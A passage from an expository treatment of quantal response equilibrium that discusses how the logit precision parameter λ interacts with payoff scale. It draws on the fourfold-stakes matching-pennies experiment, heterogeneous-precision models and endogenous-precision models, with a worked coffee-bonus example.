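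Researchers who learn an opponent's payoffs by varying their own play therefore have to get λ from somewhere else. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) study a leader who announces a mixed strategy and a follower who responds to it by the logit rule. If λ is known, and a leader with m actions can see the follower's exact probabilities, m suitably chosen strategies are enough to recover the follower's payoff differences. Wu, Fang and colleagues cite experimental estimates of λ between 4 and 16 for payoffs that run from 0 to 1. The same responses imply payoff differences four times as large at λ = 4 as at λ = 16. Since no payoff difference can exceed 1, log-odds of 3 show that λ is at least 3, but they put no upper limit on it.

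Choosing the leader's actions carefully doesn't separate λ from the scale of the costs either. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader picks the actions that make the follower's responses most informative about the follower's costs, and λ is again known. One version of the method maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which summarizes how much the responses reveal about all the unknown parameters together. If λ were also unknown and costs were proportional to the other parameters, this determinant would be zero for every leader action.

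In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) reach a similar result without assuming the logit rule. Varying only the opponent's payoffs lets them recover the shape of a player's error distribution, but they still need to fix its location and scale. They can fix the scale by setting one of the player's utility differences to 1, which again measures the errors relative to the player's own payoffs.

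### What the bonus calculation assumes

Erin's bonus can be used to estimate λ only if the bonus doesn't change λ. More generally, the invariance assumption requires that changing the payoffs not change the distribution of a player's errors. If the bonus lowered λ by 20 percent, Erin's choices would imply an original λ of about 0.73 and a D of about $1.10, instead of 0.5 and $1.60. Her two log-odds can't rule this out, because they give two equations for three unknowns: D and a value of λ for each condition.

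Haile and colleagues call invariance a strong assumption, though economists often make it. Some experiments suggest that errors grow with the stakes. But part of the appeal of quantal response models is that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes reduce their payoffs more, and this pattern would disappear if errors grew in proportion to payoff differences. Haile and colleagues find it more plausible that a player's errors stay the same when only other players' payoffs change. That weaker assumption is enough for treatments that change q through Column's payoffs. The treatment that fixes the unit pays a bonus to Row, so it needs the stronger assumption.

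A researcher can check invariance by multiplying the payoffs, as with Erin's coin toss, but the check can mislead if something other than the payoffs affects the choice. Hoelzemann and colleagues had 100 participants each play 200 games of matching pennies with varying payoffs. Participants tended to overvalue the action at the top of the screen by about €3. Suppose coffee is worth only $1 more to Erin than tea, but its place at the top of the menu adds the equivalent of 60 cents. With λ at 0.5, her log-odds are still 0.8. If the coin toss halves the $1 but not the 60 cents, they fall to 0.55 instead of 0.4, and λ appears to have risen by more than a third even though it hasn't changed. The bonus calculation would still put D at $1.60, because it doesn't separate the two parts of her preference either.

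The calculation also depends on the logit rule. If Erin's errors were normally distributed, the same two percentages would imply a D of about $1.72. The difference is small here, but Hoelzemann and colleagues strongly reject the logit rule for their participants, who made more small errors and more very large errors than the rule predicts.

The calculation also assumes that each dollar adds one unit to Erin's payoff. If a dollar adds s units, the 0.5 is λs, as in the previous section, and the 1.60 is D/s. The bonus therefore measures precision per dollar and the value of coffee in dollars.

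Larger bonuses can test these assumptions. If they all hold, a $4 bonus should raise Erin's log-odds to 2.8, and she should order coffee 94 percent of the time. If she orders it less often, λ may have fallen, or the second $2 may be worth less to her than the first.

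## An experiment that multiplied payoffs by four

Multiplying payoffs can test whether λ stays constant, though it can't separate λ from the payoff scale. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) ran this test in the laboratory for *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*. When they made every prize in a game four times as large, the players' choices hardly changed, and the estimated λ fell by almost two thirds.

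### The four games

All four games have the same layout as Row and Column's game, and the loser again gets nothing. Prizes are in dimes.

| Game | Row's prize for Up and Left | Row's prize for Down and Right | Column's prize | Nash Up | Nash Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 36 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Game B multiplies Column's prizes in Game A by four, and Game C multiplies both players' prizes by four. Neither change affects the Nash equilibrium. Game D lowers only Row's large prize, which changes the equilibrium. Its prizes have the same proportions as those in the game Jack Ochs studied.

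The experiment had eight sessions, each with 12 Caltech students. In each session, the students played two of the games for 50 rounds each. The six pairs in a session therefore played each game 300 times, for a total of 4,800 plays across all sessions. Game A appeared in six sessions, B and C in four each, and D in two.

### Predictions with a constant λ

In Game A, Row plays Up more than half the time, so Right is Column's better action. If λ is the same in every game, the logit QRE predicts that Column will play Left less often in Game B than in Game A, because Column's larger prizes in B make Column more sensitive to Right's advantage. Up gives Row a high payoff only when Column plays Left, so Row should play Up less often too.

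Only Row's prizes grow from B to C. Row becomes more sensitive to Up's advantage and should play Up more often. Column should respond by playing Left less often.

Both players' prizes are four times as large in Game C as in Game A, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by four in Game A. Left should again become rarer. The prediction for Up depends on λ, because Up becomes more common as λ rises to about 1.2 per dime and less common after that.

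The table compares the observed frequencies with the logit QRE at λ = 5.38 per dime, the value McKelvey and colleagues estimated from Game A.

| Game | Up, observed | Up at λ = 5.38 | Left, observed | Left at λ = 5.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.643 | 0.690 | 0.241 | 0.115 |
| B | 0.630 | 0.550 | 0.244 | 0.104 |
| C | 0.594 | 0.551 | 0.257 | 0.101 |
| D | 0.550 | 0.619 | 0.328 | 0.218 |

Left should have become rarer from A to B and again from B to C, but it became slightly more common both times. Up should have become more common from B to C, but became rarer. Up fell from A to B, as predicted, but only by about one percentage point instead of 14. McKelvey and colleagues found no significant support for any of the four predictions they tested about payoff size.

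Row's mistakes are especially hard to reconcile with a constant λ. Given how often Column actually played each action, Up paid Row an average of 14 cents more per round than Down in Game A and 63 cents more in Game C. Although choosing Down cost Row more than four times as much in C, Row chose it slightly more often there, 41 percent of the time compared with 36 percent in A.

### How the estimates of λ changed

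McKelvey and colleagues also estimated λ separately for each game. The intervals below, calculated from the observed frequencies, contain every λ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, the usual criterion for a 95 percent interval. They are calculated as if each play were an independent observation, but the same students played 50 rounds of each game, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

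| Game | λ per dime | 95 percent interval | Up at this λ | Left at this λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.38 | 4.7 to 6.3 | 0.690 | 0.115 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.90 | 0.711 | 0.220 |
| C | 1.97 | 1.6 to 2.6 | 0.635 | 0.107 |
| D | 7.33 | 4.4 to 18 | 0.590 | 0.210 |

McKelvey and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that λ is the same in all four games. Much of the evidence comes from game B, where using game A's λ lowers the log-likelihood by about 91. Using A's λ in game C lowers it by about 12. A drop of 2 would already be significant.

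Games A and C are the easiest to compare because C's prizes are exactly four times A's. With A's prizes as the unit, the product of λ and the payoff scale is 5.38 in A and 4 × 1.97 = 7.88 in C. If λ had stayed constant, the product in C would have been 21.5. If the students had responded only to the proportions of the prizes, it would have stayed at 5.38. The estimate of 7.88 is much closer to 5.38.

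These numbers add little to the fact that play was similar in the two games. They don't show whether the students' errors grew, measured in dimes, or whether each dime mattered less to them, perhaps because they judged each prize relative to the others in the same game.

### Poor fit within each game

The estimates are also hard to interpret because the model with one λ fits badly even when λ is estimated separately for each game. In Game A, it predicts that Column plays Left 11.5 percent of the time, less than half the observed frequency. In Game C, it predicts 10.7 percent, while the observed frequency is 25.7 percent.

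We can estimate each player's λ separately by dividing the log-odds of their observed choices by the payoff advantage they faced. In Game A, Up's advantage is 10(0.241) − 1 = 1.41 dimes and Row's log-odds of Up are 0.588, so Row's λ is 0.42. Right's advantage for Column is only 2(0.643) − 1 = 0.286 dimes, but Column's log-odds of Right are 1.147, so Column's λ is 4.0. With a λ of 4.0, Row would have played Up more than 99 percent of the time.

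A single λ can't match both players' choices. The best-fitting equilibrium in Game A has a high λ, and in it Column plays Left only slightly more often than in the Nash equilibrium. At that frequency, Up's advantage over Down is only about 0.15 dimes, so even a precise Row plays Down fairly often. The estimate of 5.38 is therefore higher than either player's own λ, and it depends on a predicted frequency of Left that is much lower than the observed one.

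The table repeats the separate calculation for the other games. The last two columns show each player's λ multiplied by that player's payoff scale, measured relative to the prizes in A.

| Game | Row's λ | Column's λ | Row's λ × scale | Column's λ × scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 4.0 | 0.42 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.37 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| C | 0.061 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 5.6 |

Each player's λ falls sharply when their own prizes quadruple, but not when the other player's do. Only Column's prizes quadruple from A to B, and Column's λ falls by a factor of 3.7 while Row's barely changes. Only Row's prizes quadruple from B to C, and Row's λ falls by a factor of 6 while Column's rises a little.

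This pattern roughly fits the weaker invariance assumption that Haile and colleagues preferred, which covers only changes in other players' payoffs. It is much harder to reconcile with the stronger assumption behind Erin's bonus calculation.

Game D is missing from the table because Right's advantage there was only a tenth of a dime. The estimate of Column's λ in that game is about 7, but it would have been about 5 if Up's frequency had been two percentage points higher, and about 12 if it had been two points lower.

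### The noisy Nash model

The noisy Nash model is a common benchmark for quantal response models. In it, players use their Nash probabilities some of the time and otherwise pick an action at random. Like the logit QRE with one λ, it has a single free parameter, the share of Nash play. In these games it always predicts that Row plays Up half the time, and it can match Column's frequency of Left exactly.

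The table gives each model's log-likelihood per 1,000 plays, with separate parameters for each game. If both players guessed at random, the value would be −1386. The last column is the highest value that any fixed pair of frequencies could achieve.

| Game | Logit QRE with one λ | Noisy Nash | Share of Nash play | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1271 | −1245 | 65% | −1204 |
| B | −1231 | −1249 | 64% | −1215 |
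| C | −1337 | −1263 | 61% | −1245 |
| D | −1362 | −1326 | 57% | −1321 |

The noisy Nash model fits better in three of the four games, even though it can't explain why Row played Up more than half the time in every game. In Game C, the logit QRE achieves only about a third of the possible improvement over pure guessing.

The share of Nash play has no payoff unit, and multiplying a player's payoffs doesn't change the model's predictions. The estimated share is 65 percent in A and 61 percent in C, so the model needs only a small adjustment, while the logit QRE needs a large change in λ. However, the model also predicts that people are no more likely to avoid a mistake that loses them a lot than one that loses them a little. Quantal response models were meant to improve on that prediction.

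### Letting λ differ between people

McKelvey and colleagues responded to the poor fit by letting λ vary from person to person. They assumed a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of λ is normally distributed. This version fitted the data significantly better than the one with a single λ.

It also depends on an unusual assumption about players' beliefs. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) describes each player as thinking that everyone else is exactly like themselves. A player with λ = 8 therefore plays the equilibrium of a game in which everyone has λ = 8. The predicted frequencies are an average over many such equilibria.

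A version with only two types of player shows how this helps. In the equilibrium of Game A at λ = 0.2, the frequencies of Up and Left are 0.682 and 0.482. At λ = 8, they are 0.633 and 0.107. If 36 percent of players are the imprecise type (λ = 0.2) and 64 percent are the precise type (λ = 8), the averages are 0.651 and 0.242, within a percentage point of the observed frequencies. No single λ comes close to both numbers. The precise type plays Up only 63.3 percent of the time because these players wrongly expect Column to play Left only 10.7 percent of the time.

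The model needs mistaken beliefs to explain these results. Rogers and colleagues also study a version in which λ varies but players know its distribution, and so have correct beliefs about how often others take each action. If Row and Column come from the same population, that version can't reproduce the results of Game A, whatever the distribution of λ. With correct beliefs, Row expects the better action to earn 1.41 dimes more than the other action, while Column expects a difference of only 0.286 dimes. A person with any given λ is at least as likely to choose the better action when its advantage is larger, so Row should choose it at least as often as Column does. But Row chose it 64 percent of the time and Column 76 percent. The same comparison rules out this version in the other three games.

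Variation between people therefore improves the fit only when combined with a second assumption. Row and Column could instead differ systematically in their λ, or a dime could be worth less to Row, who is playing for larger prizes. We can't tell from the frequencies alone which of these explanations is right.

### The centre of the distribution also falls

λ still falls from Game A to Game C when the model allows it to vary across players. The centre of the fitted distribution is 4.48 per dime in Game A and exactly a quarter of that, 1.12, in Game C, as if the players had divided every prize in C by four before deciding what to do. If the single λ had fallen only because it summarised a varied group poorly, the distribution would be the same in both games.

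In the two-type example, if each type keeps its λ in Game C, the average frequencies should be 0.66 for Up and 0.19 for Left. If each type's λ falls by a factor of four, the averages should stay at 0.65 and 0.24. The observed frequencies were 0.594 and 0.257. Both predictions are too high for Up, but the second is much closer for Left.

The evidence supports a large fall in λ per dime better than it supports a fall by a factor of exactly four. McKelvey and colleagues found the best-fitting distributions by a grid search, which tries a limited set of values and keeps the best one. This can produce an exact ratio even when the ratio of the true best-fitting values is somewhat higher or lower. They reported no intervals for the centres, so it's unclear how far each could move without noticeably worsening the fit. The spread of the distribution also differs between the two games, and changing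 the spread changes the average λ even if the centre stays the same.

### Why a single λ understates average precision

Variation between people also affects how to interpret an estimate of a single λ. In *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, Golman (2011) proved that for symmetric games with two actions, fitting one λ to a group whose members have different values always gives an estimate below the group's average.

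His example comes from an experiment in which 214 people played a game where one action pays 1 unit more than the other, whatever the opponent does. They chose the better action 90 percent of the time. The log-odds of that choice are ln 9, so a researcher who assumes everyone has the same λ would estimate it as 2.20. But half the group could have λ = 1.52 and choose the better action 82 percent of the time, while the other half have λ = 3.85 and choose it 98 percent of the time. The group as a whole would still choose it 90 percent of the time, but its average λ would be 2.68.

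The fitted λ is too low because increases in precision prevent fewer and fewer errors. A person who already chooses correctly 98 percent of the time can't improve much, so very precise people do little to offset the errors of imprecise ones. When the better action's advantage is small, everyone's probability of choosing it is close to a half and rises almost in proportion to λ, so the fitted value approaches the average. When the advantage is large, nearly all the remaining errors come from the least precise people, and Golman proved that the fitted λ approaches the lowest λ in the group.

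The fitted λ can therefore change with the stakes even if nobody's own λ does. If we multiply the payoffs in this example by four, the two halves of the group choose the better action 99.8 percent and almost 100 percent of the time, and the fitted λ falls from 2.20 to 1.70. Golman gives a more extreme case in which half the group has a λ of about 1.39 and the other half about 461. This group also chooses the better action 90 percent of the time, but dividing the payoffs by 100 raises the fitted λ from 2.2 to about 108. He concludes that a single λ estimated in one game is a poor predictor of the estimate in another.

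He could prove the bias only for two actions, but simulations suggest that it is also common with more than two. In 8,013 simulated cases, the fitted λ was below the group's average λ 93 percent of the time, and was typically 85 percent of that average.

This bias could explain part of the fall in λ from Game A to Game C, but not why play stayed almost the same. In Golman's setting, larger payoffs make every person with a positive λ less likely to err, so the group must make fewer mistakes and the fitted λ must fall by a smaller factor than the payoffs rise. But Row made mistakes slightly more often in Game C, and Row's λ fell by a factor of about 7 while Up's advantage rose by a factor of 4.5. Golman's theorem also doesn't apply directly to these games, which aren't symmetric, or to players who mistakenly think that everyone shares their λ. The lognormal model already allows λ to vary between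 people, yet the centre of its λ distribution still falls.

Therefore, either the students' response to money changed between the games, or the logit rule with payoffs in dimes describes that response badly. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) explore the second possibility in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*. They refit all four games with a single error parameter and a utility function in which each extra dime is worth less than the one before.

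## Precision estimates from other games, stakes and currencies

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's four games were all versions of matching pennies, and the players were all students at one university. If λ is a stable feature of how people choose, a value estimated in one game should predict play in very different games, provided the payoffs are in the same unit. Haile and colleagues point out that researchers who vary the payoffs typically estimate a new λ for each treatment. This improves the fit, but it doesn't show whether a λ estimated in one treatment predicts play in another.

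### One λ in several games

The most favourable result that Haile and colleagues list comes from the traveler's dilemma. An airline loses two travellers' luggage, and each claims an amount between 180 and 300. The airline pays both the lower claim, but adds a reward of R for the traveller who made it and deducts R from the other. Each traveller gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so in Nash equilibrium both claim 180 for any R above 1. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2011) describes an experiment in which around 80 percent of subjects claimed the maximum when R was 5. Claims approached 180 only when R was much larger.

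Noisy choice can explain this. If the other traveller is equally likely to claim any amount, the best claim is about 300 − 2R, which is 290 when R is 5 and 200 when R is 50. In 1999, Monica Capra and her co-authors showed that a QRE with a single error distribution can account for the effect of changing R. However, changing R affects only the reward and the penalty, so their result doesn't test what happens when the experimenter multiplies every payoff.

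Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed error distribution in a 2002 paper on auctions and rejected it. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the games they studied. They suggested that the size of errors depends on the scale of payoffs, as did Timothy Cason and Stanley Reynolds.

Haile and colleagues cite two studies in which the best-fitting error distribution changed as players gained experience. Two estimates of λ can therefore differ because one group had played more rounds, even if both groups played for the same money.

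### The same game at different stakes

Experiments that change only the stakes give a cleaner test of whether λ is constant. If an experimenter multiplies all payoffs by c and play doesn't change, the fitted λ falls by a factor of c. This is evidence against a constant λ, as long as play would have changed noticeably under a constant λ.

Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, ran such a test at the Delhi School of Economics. They used one game with four actions per player and a similar one with six. Each game had two versions, one paying the winner of each round 5 rupees and the other 10. Twenty students played each version, in fixed pairs, for 40 rounds. The students earned about 150 rupees on average, when a month's room and board in a student dormitory cost about 600.

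The students' play differed substantially from the equilibrium in every version, and doubling the prize to 10 rupees made no material difference. If people make fewer errors when errors cost more, the students should have made fewer for the larger prize. Mookherjee and Sopher also estimated how strongly the students' choices followed their past payoffs. These estimates varied considerably between games but showed no clear pattern with the stakes.

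This is fairly weak evidence against a constant λ. Doubling is a small change, and different students played for each prize. In games where players must randomize, even a large change in λ can have little effect on how often they take each action, because their opponents also adjust.

*Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) lists more experiments on scale effects. Researchers found no evidence of these effects in two-player betting games, public goods games, or games with three or four actions per player and no dominant action. They did find effects in ultimatum games and in centipede games, where two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or continue. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves found effects in games with four actions per player that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions.

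Friedman's impression is that raising the stakes usually has little effect unless they rise by a very large factor and the game requires several steps of reasoning. One possible explanation is that people think further ahead when more money is involved. In a logit QRE, this would appear as a change in λ, even if people were no more precise in choosing between the payoffs they expected.

### Pooling experiments paid in different units

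Researchers who fit one λ to several experiments have to decide what a point was worth in each. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten data sets, with 142 games and 13,863 observations. A point was worth 1 cent in some experiments and 10 cents in another, so they converted all payoffs into expected cents.

The unit in which payoffs are measured matters when data from different experiments are pooled, though not within a single experiment, where λ adjusts to it. Suppose that in two experiments a player's log-odds of choosing an action rise by 0.1 for each extra point it pays, and that a point is worth 1 cent in the first and 10 cents in the second. If payoffs are measured in points, λ is 0.1 in both experiments. If they are measured in cents, λ is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, and a single estimate would fit at least one of them badly.

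Even the value of a point in cents can be uncertain. In one of the ten studies, a point was worth 40 cents, but the experimenters paid each subject for only one randomly chosen game out of 18. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore valued a point at 2.2 cents. If log-odds rise by 0.1 per point, λ is 0.045 for each expected cent. But subjects may have treated each game as though it were the one that counted, in which case they were playing for 40 cents a point and λ is 0.0025 for each cent.

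A λ estimated with payoffs in cents should be multiplied by 100 if the payoffs are converted to dollars, since a λ of 0.05 for payoffs in cents equals a λ of 5 for payoffs in dollars. Wright and Leyton-Brown mistakenly write that it should be divided by 100, but this doesn't affect their procedure because they converted the payoffs and not λ.

Their comparison of models also tests whether λ carries over to other games, because they estimated each model on nine tenths of the games and used it to predict play in the rest. In the pooled data, QRE predicted less well than two models in which people reason only a few steps ahead. Those two models use only the order of the expected payoffs, so they don't need a common unit. QRE may have done worse because people don't reason as it assumes, or because a single λ, measured per expected cent, doesn't suit all ten experiments.

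The model with the best predictions combines limited reasoning with the logit rule, so it needs a common unit as much as QRE does. Its better predictions therefore suggest that the unit wasn't the only problem. However, the model has five parameters, three of them precisions, which makes it more flexible than QRE.

### Changing the unit and changing the stakes

Converting λ along with the payoffs also answers the objection, raised earlier, that equivalent utility functions lead to different quantal response equilibria. Multiplying the prizes by 100, unlike rewriting them in cents, changes how much the players can win, so the predictions stay the same only if the players change how they respond to a dollar.

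Hilbe's objection that QRE's prediction can change when the same action is listed twice is harder to answer. In one of his examples, two players earn $1.80 each if both choose High and $0.90 each if both choose Low, and one of them can take a safe $0.40 instead. As λ grows, the curve of logit equilibria that starts from uniform play leads to High, but it leads to Low if the safe option appears twice under different names.

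Listing an option twice doubles its odds against every other option, which has the same effect as adding (ln 2)/λ to its payoff. If λ is 0.5 per dollar, this is equivalent to adding $1.39. If payoffs are measured in cents, λ is 0.005 and the equivalent addition is 139 cents, the same amount, so changing the unit does not remove the effect.

Hilbe proved that every rule whose predictions vary smoothly with payoffs is sensitive to duplicate actions, unless it sometimes rates a dominated action as best. Suppose one of the opponent's actions appears three times, and we slightly raise our payoff against one of the copies. If duplicates don't matter, raising it against two copies must have the same effect, because both games contain the same distinct actions. But with a smooth rule, two small increases have about twice the effect of one. The effect must therefore be zero, so the predictions can't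 depend on our payoffs.

A similar argument shows why it is hard to make a quantal response model insensitive to the stakes. Suppose the probability of choosing the better of two actions depends only on D, the difference between their expected payoffs, and doesn't change when D is multiplied by any positive number. Then the probability stays the same as D shrinks toward zero. When D is zero, the player chooses each action half the time, so a continuous rule must give a probability of one half for every D.

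Friedman proved more generally that a QRE that explains the usual departures from Nash equilibrium can be unaffected by adding a constant to all payoffs or by multiplying them all by a constant, but not by both. The argument above doesn't apply to Luce's rule, because the rule depends on the ratio of the payoffs instead of their difference, but adding a constant to the payoffs still changes its choice probabilities.

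### Noise in beliefs

Friedman proposes a model in which the errors are in players' beliefs. Each player has a noisy belief about how often the opponent takes each action and chooses the best response to that belief. In Row and Column's game, Row plays Up whenever the believed probability of Left is above one third. This threshold is Column's Nash frequency of Left, so it doesn't depend on the payoff scale. Raising only the large prize from 2 to 4 lowers the threshold to one fifth, so Row plays Up more often.

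The model can therefore explain why a larger prize attracts Row without implying that play depends on the stakes. In McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games A, B and C, Row's threshold is 0.1 and Column's is 0.5, so the model predicts the same play in all three. Observed play was similar. Friedman found that the model fits about as well as logit QRE in games of similar scale and predicts better across games of different scales.

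If players make the same errors after all payoffs are multiplied by c, the λ estimated by fitting a logit QRE to their choices falls by a factor of c. A lower estimate of λ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people choose less precisely.

However, the model implies that stakes never matter, and Friedman accepts that this may be too extreme. It also rules out dominated actions unless players sometimes choose at random. *Stochasticity in Games* describes Friedman's experiment with Jeremy Ward, which recorded people's actions and beliefs. Noise in both was important, so noise in beliefs alone is unlikely to explain every departure from Nash equilibrium.

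### Choosing how precise to be

A different approach keeps the logit rule and lets λ respond to the stakes. In *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020), each player chooses λ at a cost, taking the other players' behaviour as given. Work by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber from 1997 also made λ a choice. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) illustrates the approach with a cost of θλ², where θ is a positive constant.

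Suppose one action pays D more than another, and let P be the logit probability of choosing it. Compared with always taking the worse action, the player gains PD − θλ². A small increase in λ raises P at a rate of DP(1 − P), so the best λ satisfies

D²P(1 − P) = 2θλ.

Now multiply the payoffs by c, and let x be the log-odds, λcD. Replacing D with cD and multiplying both sides by cD gives

x/[P(1 − P)] = (cD)³/(2θ).

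The left side increases with x, so higher stakes always make the better action more likely, but λ can rise or fall. When x is small, the left side is about 4x, so x grows roughly in proportion to c³ and λ to c². When x is large, the left side grows roughly exponentially, so x grows only with the logarithm of c and λ falls almost in proportion to 1/c. The table uses a D of $1 and a θ of about 0.098, which makes λ equal to 1 at the original stakes.

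| Stakes (c) | λ per dollar | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 54% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 93% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 98.7% |
| 8 | 0.76 | 99.8% |

λ is highest when the player chooses the better action about 92 percent of the time. Below that point, higher stakes make extra precision more valuable, but above it there are few errors left to prevent. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would conclude that λ rises with the stakes, while one who compared only the last two would conclude that it falls.

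Changing dollars to cents doesn't have this effect, because it also multiplies the cost of precision by 100. The player makes the same choices, and λ is exactly 100 times smaller.

This model doesn't explain the fourfold experiment. Row chose Up 64 percent of the time in Game A, where Up's advantage was 1.41 dimes, and 59 percent of the time in Game C, where it was 6.28 dimes. If we use Row's choices in A to set θ, the model predicts that Row will choose Up about 98 percent of the time in C, given how Column actually played. A constant λ would predict 93 percent. A different cost function wouldn't help much, because the probability of the better action rises with the stakes for any cost that grows at an increasing rate with λ.

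### Precision built up by learning

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, assumes players become more precise with experience, but only while play is stable. They start at λ = 0 (written β in the paper) and repeatedly respond to each other by the logit rule. If play settles, they can estimate their payoffs more accurately, so λ rises a little. This continues until λ is so high that play no longer settles.

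In Row and Column's game, repeated substitution stopped converging once λ passed about 1.7. Compte's rule would therefore limit λ to about 1.7, where Row plays Up about 60 percent of the time and Column plays Left about 41 percent of the time. If we multiply both players' payoffs by c, their responses at λ/c are the same as they were at λ before. The limit becomes about 1.7/c, and the players' choices at the limit stay the same.

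Compte notes that this agrees with McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's data and sees no reason to fit the same λ to every game, because some games are easier to learn than others. The table applies the rule to three of their games, assuming that both players have the same λ.

| Game | Limit of λ per dime | Up, observed | Up, predicted | Left, observed | Left, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.66 | 0.643 | 0.88 | 0.241 | 0.22 |
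| B | 0.56 | 0.630 | 0.72 | 0.244 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.594 | 0.88 | 0.257 | 0.22 |

The model correctly predicts that A and C will look alike, and its predictions for Left are close. But it greatly overstates how often Row plays Up. It also predicts that the frequency of Up will fall by 16 percentage points from A to B, where only Column's prizes are larger, but the observed fall was about one point. The model's predictions are unaffected by stakes only when both players' payoffs change by the same factor.

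Compte acknowledges that λ would reach a higher limit if players adjusted more gradually. In Game A, a higher limit would lower the prediction for Up but push the prediction for Left further below the observed frequency.

### Payoffs judged against their range

Players may also judge each payoff relative to the range between the best and worst payoffs they could get. Then λ equals k divided by this range, where k has no unit. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by c multiplies the range by c, so λ becomes λ/c and the player's response to any given behaviour by the opponent stays the same. This doesn't contradict the argument about D above, because λ depends here on the whole payoff table and not just on the expected payoffs.

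In McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games, the loser gets nothing, so each player's payoff range equals their largest prize. The table multiplies this range by the player's λ, calculated using only that player's choices. If differences in range explained all the differences in λ, every entry would be the same.

| Game | Row's λ × range | Column's λ × range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.3 | 4.4 |
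| C | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| D | 1.3 | 7.2 |

In Game A, Column's λ per dime is almost ten times Row's, but the two players are nearly equal once we allow for the range. The adjustment also works fairly well in Game B but less well in C and D, although Column's figure for D is very uncertain.

The choice of unit also affects how we interpret the difference between the two players. Friedman and Mauersberger analysed these games without assuming the logit rule. They count one player as less noisy than the other if that player chooses the better action more often even though the action has a smaller advantage. By this measure, Column is less noisy than Row in all four games.

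They suggest that Column has an easier decision. Column's two prizes are equal, so Column only has to guess which action Row is more likely to take, while Row also has to allow for unequal prizes. But their measure compares the players' advantages in money. If we divide each advantage by the player's own range, Column's is larger in Games A, B and C. Column's better choices in those games are then what we would expect if both players were equally noisy. Only Game D still suggests that Column is less noisy.

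Friedman and Mauersberger also cite another experiment in which players with equal prizes chose the best response more often, even when the players' stated beliefs implied the same difference in expected payoff. This supports their explanation, but again only if equal differences in payoff matter equally to both players.

### What changing precision does to the bonus estimate

In the example of Erin's morning drink, λ was 0.5 per dollar and coffee was worth $1.60 more to her than tea. The models above show how wrong the estimates from her $2 bonus can be if the bonus changes λ.

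Suppose first that Erin chooses her precision λ at a cost of θλ², with θ set so that she chooses λ = 0.5 before the bonus. The bonus raises the advantage of coffee from $1.60 to $3.60. This makes precision more valuable, so she raises λ to 0.73.

Now suppose that coffee is worth $5 to Erin and that she judges drinks against a range from getting nothing to getting coffee. The bonus raises the top of the range from $5 to $7, so λ falls from 0.5 to 0.36. The last two columns of the table show what a researcher who assumes that λ is constant would estimate in each case.

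| How λ behaves | λ with the bonus | Log-odds with the bonus | Estimated λ | Estimated value of coffee over tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.50 | $1.60 |
| Chosen at a cost | 0.73 | 2.64 | 0.92 | $0.87 |
| Divided by the range | 0.36 | 1.29 | 0.24 | $3.29 |

When λ changes, the estimate lies outside the range between the old and new values of λ. If Erin chooses her precision, the researcher attributes the whole increase in her log-odds to the $2, although part of it comes from the higher λ. If she judges payoffs against their range, the lower λ offsets part of the bonus's effect.

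The coin toss from the earlier example would detect the first problem but not the second. Halving Erin's chance of getting her drink makes precision less valuable, so if she chooses λ, her log-odds fall below the 0.4 that a constant λ predicts. But the toss doesn't change her best and worst possible outcomes. If λ depends on the range between them, which stays at $5, then λ stays at 0.5 and her log-odds are exactly 0.4. The researcher would conclude that λ is constant, and then overestimate the value of coffee by a factor of two.

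Learning causes a different problem. Under Compte's assumptions, Erin's precision would keep rising with experience because she has no opponent whose play could become unstable. If the researcher observes all the mornings without the bonus first, part of the increase in her log-odds will come from extra practice. Alternating mornings with and without the bonus would reduce this bias.

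## Telling curved utility from falling precision in matching pennies

The previous section's explanations of constant play assumed that each extra dime is worth the same to a player. If each extra dime is worth less than the one before, quadrupling the prizes raises their utility less than fourfold, and players respond less than a researcher who measures payoffs in dimes would expect. The researcher may then report a fall in λ even though λ per unit of utility has not changed.

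### Why scaling the prizes can't separate the two

Suppose the utility of winning m dollars is mʳ, with r between 0 and 1. A lower r means that utility flattens faster and the person is more averse to risk. Multiplying a prize by c multiplies its utility by cʳ, since (cm)ʳ = cʳmʳ. A person with linear utility responds in the same way to this change in the prize if their λ is also multiplied by cʳ⁻¹, because c · cʳ⁻¹ = cʳ.

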